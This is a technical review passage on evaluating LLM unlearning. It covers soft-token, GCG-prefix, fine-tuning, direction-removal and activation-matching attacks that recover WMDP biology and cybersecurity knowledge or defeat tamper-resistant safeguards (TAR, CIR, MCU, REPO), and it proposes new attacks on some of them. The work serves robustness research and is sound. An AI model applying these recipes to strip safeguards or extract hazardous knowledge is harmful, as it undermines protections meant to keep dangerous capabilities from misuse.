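*The Geometry of Ignorance* proposes a way to detect suppressed knowledge without attacking the model. The tester takes a question about a subject, replaces the identifying name, and subtracts the activation for the altered question from the activation for the original. The difference should mostly reflect what the model associates with the name. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

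One measure of scatter divides the questions into ten batches, averages the differences within each batch and rescales each average to length 1. It then takes the mean squared distance between pairs of batches. For two vectors a and b of length 1,

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity of a and b)

so the measure is 0 when all batches agree and about 2 when they are unrelated. Across ten models, it was 1.2 lower on average for questions about Harry Potter than for questions about TOFU's invented authors, whom the models had never encountered.

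The gap appeared in all ten models, but knowledge may not be the only cause. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so the 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five people, while the 96 Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world. Differences for unrelated names might scatter more even if the model knew all of them. Comparing one real author with one invented author would be a cleaner test.

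The measure seems more useful for identifying which kind of unlearning a developer used. On Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent removed all overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones but left the scatter almost unchanged. *The Geometry of Ignorance* concludes that gradient ascent and DPO act mainly on the model's outputs and leave its internal representation of the subject largely intact, while RMU changes the geometry more. An attacker who found little scatter would therefore have reason to look for suppression near the output.

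A change in the scatter is harder to interpret because RMU's noise may also cause one. If the noise appears only when the question contains the name, every difference includes the same vector. The differences would then point in similar directions and look like evidence of knowledge, regardless of what the model had stored. Removing the noise direction before measuring the scatter might avoid this problem.

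The measures are also only moderate predictors of how well an attack works. Across about 45 unlearned models, worked examples in the prompt tended to recover less from models with more scatter between batches (a rank correlation of −0.51). But activation steering and GCG tended to recover more from models that scored higher on related measures of scatter (+0.48 and +0.45). *The Geometry of Ignorance* suggests that worked examples need one coherent direction, while the other two attacks benefit from having more directions, but it doesn't test this explanation. Worked examples also had almost no effect on average, so the first correlation concerns small differences. With correlations this size, an attacker who tried steering or GCG first because scatter was high would often make the wrong choice.

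## Telling recovered knowledge from false recovery

An attacker who keeps adjusting layers, strengths and prompts until a model's score rises may not have recovered any knowledge. The attack itself may have supplied the answers, or it may have repaired a model that unlearning had broken.

### Input vectors that can produce any text

An attacker who has a model's weights can replace typed input with soft tokens, which are vectors that needn't correspond to any word, and use the model's gradients to adjust them until the model produces a chosen text. Researchers had used soft tokens to extract supposedly unlearned facts. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025) asked whether extracting a fact this way shows that the model had kept it.

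They took questions about TOFU's invented authors, added soft tokens after each question, and trained those tokens for up to 3,000 steps to make the model produce the correct answer. If that failed, they doubled the number of soft tokens and tried again. The table gives the average number of soft tokens needed for some of their versions of Llama-2-7B.

| Version of the model | Soft tokens needed |
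|---|---|
| Trained on the authors | 2.95 |
| Then unlearned with gradient ascent | 3.34 |
| Then unlearned with NPO | 3.11 |
| Then trained to say "I don't know" | 3.40 |
| Never trained on the authors | 3.07 |

The number varied a lot from question to question, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between models. But the model in the last row had never encountered the authors and still produced the answers about as easily as the others. An auditor who treated a successful extraction as proof of stored knowledge would have wrongly concluded that this model knew about the authors.

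Chen and colleagues also left out the question and trained soft tokens to produce strings of random characters, which no model could have memorised. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. A soft token has more than enough capacity to encode 150 random characters. Each character came from a set of 94 and carries about 6.6 bits of information, so 150 carry about 1,000 bits. A soft token in these models consists of 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at 16 bits per number, while an ordinary token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries only about 15 bits.

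The attacker also has to know the answer in advance, because it is the training target. Chen and colleagues compare the attack to prompt tuning, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a few input vectors, except that the attacker trains a new set for every answer. Soft tokens trained on some questions and tested on others would be better evidence.

### What a text prefix can carry

Enhanced GCG, the attack that searches for a prefix of ordinary tokens, passes that test, since Łucki and colleagues optimised their prefix on six WMDP questions and tested it on all 1,273. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that even this result is open to doubt. A choice among four options takes 2 bits, so 55% accuracy on about 1,300 questions requires roughly

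1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

while a prefix of 100 tokens can hold about 100 × 15 = 1,500 bits. In principle, then, the prefix could contain the answers.

But the search had access to the answers to only six questions, which amount to 12 bits. The calculation shows that the prefix has room for the remaining answers, but it doesn't show that the search could have put them there.

The paper's experiment is harder to dismiss. Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio test questions until it overfitted, then used that model and seven of the questions to optimise a prefix. When they gave the prefix to the same model without this training, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix injected knowledge.

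That explanation seems doubtful, because the rise amounts to about 177 questions and the search used seven. The prefix may instead have made a small model better at multiple-choice tests, or brought out knowledge that it had but didn't normally show. Trying the prefix on unrelated multiple-choice questions would help to decide between these two possibilities.

Whatever the explanation, a prefix raised the ordinary model's score by 14 points, even though that model had no unlearning to undo. Some of the 24 points that enhanced GCG added to the RMU model's score may therefore not come from undoing RMU. Łucki and colleagues don't report how the original Zephyr scores with their prefix, so we can't tell how many.

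### Training on some facts and testing on others

Fine-tuning can supply the answers more directly, since the training data may contain them. Even specialists can lose track of which data an attack used. Feng and colleagues cite the RMU model's recovery to 62.4% as the effect of five retain-set examples, but in the experiment by Łucki and colleagues those five examples came from the forget set. (Ten retain-set examples gave 61.6%, so the conclusion survives.)

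Deeb and Roger address this problem by splitting the forgotten facts into two parts, fine-tuning the model on one and testing it on the other. Suppose a model has unlearned the capitals of 100 countries. The attacker trains it on 50 of them, including Berlin and Madrid, and asks about the other 50. The model can't infer from Berlin or Madrid that the capital of France is Paris, so if it now answers "Paris", the knowledge must have been there already. According to Łucki and colleagues' summary of the results, RMU and two other methods failed this kind of test, because fine-tuning on part of the forgotten material brought back other parts that weren't directly related to it.

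The split works only if the two parts are independent, which is harder to arrange than it looks. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors, ten for each. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on questions about other authors. Accuracy rose significantly, although the model had never read anything about those authors. Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the benchmark. For example, if fictional authors with German names tended to come from German cities, a model could learn to guess birthplaces from names. It might also learn to recognize how the question writer phrased correct answers.

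A second model can show how large this effect is. The evaluator runs the same fine-tuning on a model that never learned any of the facts, then computes

recovery = (gain of the unlearned model) − (gain of the model that never learned)

with both gains measured on the held-out facts. This assumes that the two models learn the benchmark's patterns equally well, which may not hold if unlearning has damaged one of them.

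A disjoint split can also understate how much knowledge remains. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two unlearned models on retain-set data, using both multiple-choice questions and running text. The NPO model had been unlearned on multiple-choice questions and the RMU model on running text. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the fine-tuning format matched the unlearning format. An attacker who used the other format could conclude too early that no knowledge was left.

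### Repairing a model that unlearning broke

Fine-tuning partly repaired the Zephyr model that gradient ascent had ruined, recovering about 83% of the lost general accuracy but only about 55% of the lost accuracy on the forgotten material. An attack that specifically undid the forgetting should have recovered a larger share of the accuracy on the forgotten material than of the general accuracy. The attacker had also trained the model on 50 forget-set documents, which may have retaught it some of the answers.

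*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* offers a way to recognise such models before attacking them. For each weight θᵢ, the evaluator computes a sensitivity

Fᵢ = average over texts of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

where L is the model's loss on a text. A weight has a high sensitivity if small changes to it would strongly affect how well the model predicts that kind of text. The evaluator lists the sensitivities before and after unlearning and computes the relative change,

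shift = ‖F before − F after‖ / ‖F before‖

on three collections of text: the forget set, adjacent text from the same field that the model should still know, and general text from Wikipedia. Four rules, applied in order, then assign the model to a class:

1. If all three shifts are below 1.5%, the unlearning was a no-op.
2. If the shift on general text exceeds 1% and is at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two, the unlearning was globally destructive.
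3. If the forget set shifted more than the adjacent text, the unlearning was partially localised.
4. Otherwise, it was collateral dominant.

For Llama-3.1-8B after gradient ascent, the shifts were 4.2% on the forget set, 6.9% on adjacent text and 15.3% on general text, so the unlearning was globally destructive. For RMU they were 7.1%, 6.0% and 0.2%, so RMU narrowly counted as partially localised.

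The classes help to interpret what happens under attack. The next table shows how the same short round of fine-tuning affects four versions of this Llama model. The original model scored 69.8% on WMDP-Bio and 65.7% on general questions. ATU tries to unlearn a concept by changing how the model's activations align with it.

| Method | Class | WMDP-Bio before and after | General accuracy before and after |
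|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | No-op | 69.8%, 70.5% | 65.7%, 66.5% |
| RMU | Partially localised | 32.9%, 69.4% | 64.7%, 64.6% |
| NPO | Collateral dominant | 52.9%, 69.4% | 62.9%, 64.7% |
| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 24.7%, 24.7% | 26.8%, 28.7% |

ATU had removed nothing, and gradient ascent had left a model that couldn't answer questions about anything, yet these two methods would look the most robust if we judged only by how much the attack recovered. RMU's recovery of 36.5 points is much better evidence of suppressed knowledge, because general accuracy hardly moved.

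The class can't predict how much an attack will recover. The ruined Zephyr model and the Llama model were both globally destructive, but accuracy on the forgotten material rose by 16.5 points on Zephyr and didn't rise at all on Llama. The same method can also fall into different classes on different models. RMU was a no-op on Qwen3-32B and collateral dominant on Zephyr, so an evaluator has to classify each unlearned model separately. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* acknowledges that a large shift may reflect either removal or suppression, so classifying a model can't replace attacking it.

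The adjacent text also reveals damage that a general test can miss. The RMU version of Llama answered 58 of 100 computer-security questions from MMLU correctly, while the ATU version answered 82, but the RMU version's general accuracy was only one point lower. An attack on the RMU version could raise its cybersecurity score partly by restoring ordinary knowledge of computer security that the unlearning was not meant to remove.

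### Damage that depends on the format

Attacks can also break models, and whether they do can depend on the prompt format. When Łucki and colleagues applied direction removal to a Zephyr model that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge through NPO, its MMLU accuracy fell to 25.6%. When they used Zephyr's chat format, the same kind of attack left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged at 55.0% and recovered a little knowledge, raising cybersecurity accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, about 28% of the gap to the original model.

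The damage also depended on how the directions were estimated. Two versions that contrasted hazardous questions with harmless text, without using the original model, left MMLU at about 43% in the plain format. Because the damage varies so much, a low score after one version of an attack is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. An evaluator can only discard the runs that damaged the model and look at the others.

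### The right letter without the answer

Feng and colleagues tried two measures stricter than WMDP's usual comparison of letter probabilities. The first compares the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to each of the four answer texts after the question, so the model has to favour the answer's text rather than its letter. The second checks what the model writes.

With an enhanced GCG prefix, accuracy was 53.9% when measured by answer letter but only 26.3% in written answers. Similarly, fine-tuning attacks brought letter accuracy back to about the original level but raised accuracy by answer text much less, particularly in models unlearned with NPO.

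This fits the wrong and often overconfident answers that Łucki and colleagues got from the RMU model after a prefix made it coherent. They warn that counting keywords or asking another language model to judge the replies can therefore overestimate how well a jailbreak works.

A model that scores low on written answers may still have the knowledge, since leftover noise can spoil a sentence without hiding which option is right. The model chose the correct letter 53.9% of the time on multiple-choice questions the search didn't use, and stored knowledge is the most likely explanation. But a model that can only pick the right option would be of little use to someone who wanted to use that knowledge.

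Written answers can mislead as well if the attack optimises for them. Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest added text that would make each of three Zephyr models give the correct answer, and counted a success if that text was short enough. When the model had to write out the answer, the attack tended to succeed more often on the NPO model than on the original. This is probably because the NPO model was easier to steer toward a given text, not because NPO had taught Zephyr more about the subjects it was meant to forget.

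### Controls

Feng and colleagues propose that an evaluation should add as little information as possible to the model and should test it in the ways people will use it. They would limit attackers to a stated "injection budget", measured for instance in bits. Counting bits is a crude measure because a 100-token prefix holds 1,500 bits whether or not any of them concern biology. Control experiments can test more directly where the answers came from.

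The most informative control is to run the same attack on a model that never learned the facts. This is easy with TOFU, since any model trained before the benchmark was released will do, and this comparison showed that the soft token attack produces false recovery. But nobody has a version of Zephyr that was never trained on virology. A partial substitute would be to run the attack on questions about invented facts, written in the same format as the real questions. If the attack raised the score on those too, it would be supplying answers or exploiting the test.

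Running the attack on the original model gives a fairer ceiling. The share of the gap recovered then becomes

(attacked unlearned model − unlearned model) / (attacked original model − unlearned model)

Enhanced GCG raises the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9%, which closes 70% of the gap if the ceiling is the original model's 64.4% without the attack prefix. If the prefix also raised the original model to, say, 70%, the share would fall to 60%. For attacks that garble the question, such as spelling edits, correcting the ceiling would probably increase the share.

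Direction removal needs its own controls. Deleting a random direction tests whether any small disturbance would raise the score. This test is weak because, in 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so deleting it changes almost nothing. A stronger test is to delete a matched direction, which the attacker computes by the same method but from two groups of prompts unrelated to the forgotten subject. Deleting this direction disturbs the model by an amount more comparable to the attack itself. In the comparison of six unlearned Llama models, the recovery from ILU-RMU passed both tests.

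The evaluator needs to measure general accuracy and accuracy on adjacent subjects before and after the attack, with and without the chat format. To test written answers, the evaluator can ask the questions without showing the options and mix replies from the original, unlearned and attacked models, so that the grader doesn't know which model wrote each reply. The original model's replies provide a baseline, because a seven-billion-parameter model may pick the right option on many questions that it couldn't answer in its own words even before unlearning.

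## Unlearning methods redesigned to resist known attacks

Most redesigned methods try to resist fine-tuning, because it has recovered knowledge from a wider range of unlearned models than any other attack. Their developers usually test them with the same fine-tuning attacks that defeated older methods, which doesn't show how well they resist an attacker who has studied the new design. Other researchers have since tested one of these methods, tamper-resistant training, with attacks designed around it.

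### Rehearsing the attack during training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer first pushes forget-set activations toward random vectors, much as RMU does, and then repeats these steps 750 times:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how uncertain the attacked copy is about each next token of forget-set text.
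3. Work out which change to the copy's weights would make it more uncertain, and apply that change to the model itself.
4. Train the model on retain-set text to keep its predictions and activations there.

The third step is an approximation, because an exact calculation would have to work backwards through all 64 steps of the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues had also tried maximising the attacked copy's loss instead of its uncertainty. The model then learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but it stayed low at later steps.

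TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 70.5% to 28.1%. After fine-tuning attacks, accuracy averaged 35.2% over 26 settings, compared with 64.9% for RMU. But TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

An average is a poor summary here because an attacker can choose the setting that works. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left TAR at 30% or below, but four brought it to between 60% and 68%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's robustness varies when the attacker uses LoRA-style fine-tuning or learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks.

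### Small changes to the attack

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, attacked the published TAR model again. They used the original code to run three of the original attacks five times each, every time with a different seed, the number that sets the random choices in fine-tuning and so affects its outcome. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%. An MIT master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, also reports that one attack succeeded from some starting points and failed from others.

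Qi and colleagues then looked at why some attacks failed. In those runs, the gradients were very large at the start and the loss rose sharply within a few steps. They suspect that the large updates broke the model before it could relearn anything. Tamirisa and colleagues had changed their loss partly to avoid this kind of early explosion, but they don't seem to have fully eliminated it.

Qi and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate. Attackers often raise it gradually at the start of training, and one of the original attacks did so over 30 steps. The adjusted attack raised it over 100 steps and then let it decline. The loss fell smoothly, and the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked when they trained only on the retain set, so most of the biology knowledge must still have been in the model after unlearning.

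TAR also has a version that protects refusals instead of removing knowledge. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, attacked this version by deleting the refusal direction, which requires no fine-tuning. On one benchmark, the share of harmful requests that the protected model answered rose from 5% to 26%, compared with 85% for an unprotected model under the same attack. But Kuo and colleagues counted the attack as successful on a request if any of 96 combinations of layer and strength worked. A single combination chosen in advance reached only 6%. TAR therefore resisted this attack, although it wasn't designed to. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test of models with public weights, because users can manipulate prompts or activations with less effort.

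### Forgetting Germany without forgetting capitals

TAR was designed to block relearning without first identifying why relearning is so easy. Sondej and Yang (2025) start with that question in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by removing the fact, but also by impairing how the model processes the word "capital" or the sentence pattern. Their unlearning update for this sentence disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as it disrupted the original. An attacker who later trained the model on the Madrid sentence would repair what the two sentences share, which would also restore "Paris".

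The overlap comes from how training updates the weights. For one token, the update to a weight matrix is the gradient at the matrix's output multiplied by the activation at its input. The update affects any other input in proportion to the dot product of the two activations. Suppose the question about Germany has the activation (10, 1, 0) and the question about Spain has (10, 0, 1), where the first number represents what questions about capitals have in common. The dot product of Germany's activation with itself is 101, and with Spain's it is 100, so an update meant for Germany affects Spain 99% as much.

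Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) deletes the common part before computing the update. With (0, 1, 0) in place of (10, 1, 0), the dot products are 1 for Germany and 0 for Spain. The update changes only the intended fact, but it needs much larger steps, or more of them, to have the same effect.

Nothing in a real model marks which part is common, so CIR estimates it from frequency. It removes the average activation and the 24 directions along which activations vary most, and does the same for gradients with 36 directions. It applies this only to feed-forward blocks and recalculates the directions after each pass through the data.

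CIR also stops unlearning early, once the model's loss on ordinary Wikipedia text has risen by 0.1%. Across 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang found that a fine-tuning attack usually reversed whatever the model forgot after its loss on retain-set text had risen by that amount, while what it forgot earlier stayed forgotten. They chose the threshold by trial and error, as the highest one for which this pattern held, so it may not carry over to other models.

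CIR works with different unlearning losses. Sondej and Yang pair it with one called MLP Breaking, which trains the output of each feed-forward block to be perpendicular to its original output. They first tried losses that act only on the model's final scores. The best of these stopped the model from producing the hazardous answers, but the model could still select them in multiple-choice questions.

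### The directions that relearning reverses first

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured the directions in which unlearning and relearning move a model's activations. They recorded the outputs of feed-forward blocks in Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text and computed the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few directions accounted for most of the variation.

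Let h₀ be an activation in the original model, hᵤ the same activation after unlearning, and hᵣ the activation after the attacker has retrained the model. For the direction vₖ, Xiao and colleagues define

change ratio = |(hᵤ − h₀)·vₖ| / (sum of |(hᵤ − h₀)·vⱼ| over all directions j)

recovery ratio = ((hᵤ − hᵣ)·vₖ) / ((hᵤ − h₀)·vₖ)

The change ratio is the share of unlearning's total change that lies along the direction. The recovery ratio is the fraction of the change along that direction that relearning reversed. If unlearning moves an activation from 4 to 0 along some direction and relearning brings it back to 3.6, the recovery ratio is 0.9.

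Gradient ascent caused most of its change along the high-variance directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along them. Unlearning changed little along low-variance directions, and relearning reversed a much smaller fraction of that change. NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking showed the same pattern.

To explain it, Xiao and colleagues approximate the model as linear near its current weights. Each relearning step then closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap along a direction, and this fraction is proportional to the direction's variance σ². After T steps,

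recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. Suppose relearning has reversed 95% of the change along one direction. Then exp(−cσ²T) is 0.05, so cσ²T is about 3. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is only 0.03, and 1 − exp(−0.03) is about 3%. The attacker would need 100 times as many steps to reach 95% there too.

They also argue that extra steps may not help. Gradients from different training examples add up to repair high-variance directions, because these carry features that many texts share. The gradients largely cancel out in low-variance directions, which carry details particular to each text.

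Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore tries to confine forgetting to the low-variance directions. Before computing an unlearning loss such as RMU's, it removes the average activation and the top principal components (32 directions in total for cybersecurity and 8 for biology). CIR filters the weight updates, while MCU changes the loss, so a developer can use both.

### Accuracy after relearning

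Xiao and colleagues tested these combinations by unlearning a set of facts, then fine-tuning the model on 80% of them and testing it on the rest, so that the attack would not supply the answers. They measured accuracy as the average probability the model gave to the correct letter, and reported the highest accuracy reached in up to 100 passes through the data. The table gives their results for WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The original model scored 57.6% on these questions and 65.1% on MMLU.

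| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Share of the gap | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 87% | 49.3% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 76% | 64.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 45% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 82% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% | 65.0% |
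| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 7% | 65.3% |

When MLP Breaking included both additions, the attack recovered much less of the unlearned knowledge than it did with ordinary RMU. The model kept almost all of its general knowledge, so general damage can't explain the low recovery, though it might with NPO.

CIR accounts for most of the improvement, though. MCU alone lowered the score after relearning by 0.7 points for RMU and 3.8 for MLP Breaking. It lowered the score by 7.2 and 5.6 points when added to CIR. Some of CIR's 45% in the MLP Breaking row comes from its unusually low starting score, but MCU still helped when Xiao and colleagues compared versions with the same starting score of about 24%. Relearning raised the score to 38.9% with CIR alone and to 32.6% with both CIR and MCU.

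Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an addition that competes with MCU, did best on these questions. It trains a model so that small changes to its weights don't undo what it has learned. On the biology questions MCU did better, with 26.4% against 31.4% for SAM (lower is better). These rankings are uncertain because the held-out fifth contains only about 40 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions. On Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, MCU also lowered the scores after relearning.

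The choice of directions seems to matter. When Xiao and colleagues deleted 32 random directions from the loss instead of the dominant ones, the cybersecurity score after relearning was 37.6%, no better than with CIR alone. But the theory does not explain most of CIR's success. Models unlearned with CIR still changed mostly along high-variance directions, where the theory predicts that relearning will reverse the change, yet they resisted relearning far better than models unlearned without CIR. Xiao and colleagues suggest that CIR works by changing parts of the weights that relearning corrects slowly, which is separate from the argument about activations.

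Some of the remaining recovery may not be recovered knowledge. In Sondej and Yang's cybersecurity test, the correct answer was the longest option in about half of the 21 questions on which the attack raised accuracy, but in only one of the other seven questions. The sample is very small, but fine-tuning may have taught the model to prefer long answers.

### Training the activations back

Xiao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against their own method. The attacker has the original model and fine-tunes the unlearned one to reproduce the original's feed-forward activations on 80% of the facts. The next table compares scores after this attack and after ordinary relearning.

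| Method | Cybersecurity, relearning | Cybersecurity, activation matching | Biology, relearning | Biology, activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.0% | 58.6% | 69.0% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2% | 35.8% | 29.7% | 31.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6% | 28.7% | 26.4% | 28.0% |

Gradient ascent failed under the attack, CIR lost part of its effect, and the combination with MCU resisted best. Xiao and colleagues describe the attacker as strictly stronger than one who only relearns. The attacker does have more information, but the attack recovered more than relearning in only three of the six comparisons. On cybersecurity, it recovered less than relearning against both redesigned methods, so the 31.6% from relearning is still the strongest attack result against MCU there.

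The attack also doesn't try to overcome the slow relearning that is supposed to protect MCU. According to the formula, relearning is slow along low-variance directions because each step there is small. An attacker who knows this could find these directions by running forget-set text through the unlearned model, then scale up the gradient along each one in inverse proportion to its variance. In the earlier example, multiplying the gradient by 100 along the low-variance direction would raise its recovery from 3% to 95% in the same number of steps. This kind of correction is a standard way to speed up training, and K-FAC, the approximation Xiao and colleagues use to analyse CIR, comes from an optimiser that applies it.

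Xiao and colleagues don't report such an attack, and it might fail. If their second argument is right and the gradients along these directions are mostly noise, scaling them up would also amplify the noise. The attack would therefore test which of the two arguments explains MCU's robustness. If MCU is robust only because relearning is slow, a better optimiser should defeat it. But if the facts are stored separately, training on some of them should not bring back the others, however the attacker scales the steps.

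MLP Breaking itself may also have a weakness, because it requires a block's output to be perpendicular to the original but doesn't require the information to be removed. Suppose two facts originally produce the outputs (3, 4) and (4, 3). Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), which fully satisfies the loss but leaves the facts distinguishable. An attacker with the original model could estimate the rotation from some facts and reverse it for others. Activation matching could in principle have learned a correction like this, so its weak results are evidence against this attack working, but fitting the correction directly would be a clearer test.

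### Erasing the difference between toxic and harmless text

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, apply unlearning to toxic language instead of facts. Their method, REPO, uses prompts that each have a toxic and a harmless continuation. A small classifier reads the activation of every token after the model's last block and tries to tell which kind of continuation it came from. Training improves the classifier and, at the same time, changes the language model to make the classifier fail. The language model minimises

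α × (divergence from the original model on harmless text) − (1 − α) × (classifier's loss)

where α is between 0 and 1. If the two kinds of text had identical activations at this point, the model would also give identical probabilities for the next token, and it could not continue in a toxic way.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested REPO against direction removal and enhanced GCG, both from Łucki and colleagues, and against fine-tuning on ten toxic examples. The table shows the average toxicity of GPT-2 Medium's replies to prompts designed to provoke toxic ones, which an automated tool rated from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.513. The brackets show how much of the toxicity removed by unlearning each attack restored.

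| Method | No attack | Direction removal | Enhanced GCG | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.308 (33%) | 0.208 (1%) | 0.294 (29%) |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.335 (37%) | 0.347 (41%) | 0.377 (52%) |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.315 (31%) | 0.660 (151%) | 0.357 (46%) |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.525 (108%) | 0.389 (17%) | 0.463 (67%) |

REPO's resistance to enhanced GCG is impressive. Its advantage under direction removal comes mostly from starting with lower toxicity, since the attack restored about a third of the toxicity for REPO, NPO and DPO alike. On Gemma-2B, direction removal raised REPO's toxicity only from 0.215 to 0.217, but it didn't change the toxicity of any other method, even RMU, by more than 0.004. The attack apparently didn't work on that model, so the result is little evidence of REPO's robustness.

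None of these attacks was new. An attack designed around REPO might start with its classifier, which has only 16 hidden units and takes input only from the last block. On GPT-2 Small, REPO left more toxicity with an even simpler classifier (0.240, compared with 0.191 for the usual one), so a larger classifier might detect differences that the usual one misses. Because most of REPO's changes are in the later layers, an attacker could also look for toxic features in the earlier layers and retrain only the layers after them.

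### Old attacks and new ones

Qi and colleagues defeated TAR without a new technique. They repeated old attacks with new seeds, looked at a loss curve and lengthened the warm-up. LUNAR also withstood its developers' attacks until a red-teamer examined how the edit had changed the weights. These cases are a reason to discount robustness that only a method's developers have tested, even when they ran many attacks. TAR's developers ran 26, but nearly all were variations on fine-tuning and left the same gap in testing.

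Several newer methods have been tested less broadly than TAR. SSIUU, the penalty on suppressing neurons, was tested against retraining attacks. In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou add adversarial perturbations to selected attention heads during RMU training, then test the model by fine-tuning it on small numbers of forget-set examples.

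Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a method should withstand. They compare this to safe ratings, where TL-15 means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. MCU combined with CIR has resisted fine-tuning on related facts fairly well, with almost no loss of general ability, whereas TAR reduced general ability by more than 12 points.

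The rating doesn't cover other tools. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that MCU may need additional defences against prompts and rounding of the weights. Rounding is worth testing early because it restores knowledge when unlearning has changed each weight only slightly. CIR stops before the model's loss on ordinary text has risen by more than a fraction of a percent. If its changes to the weights are also small, storing the model in four bits might undo them.
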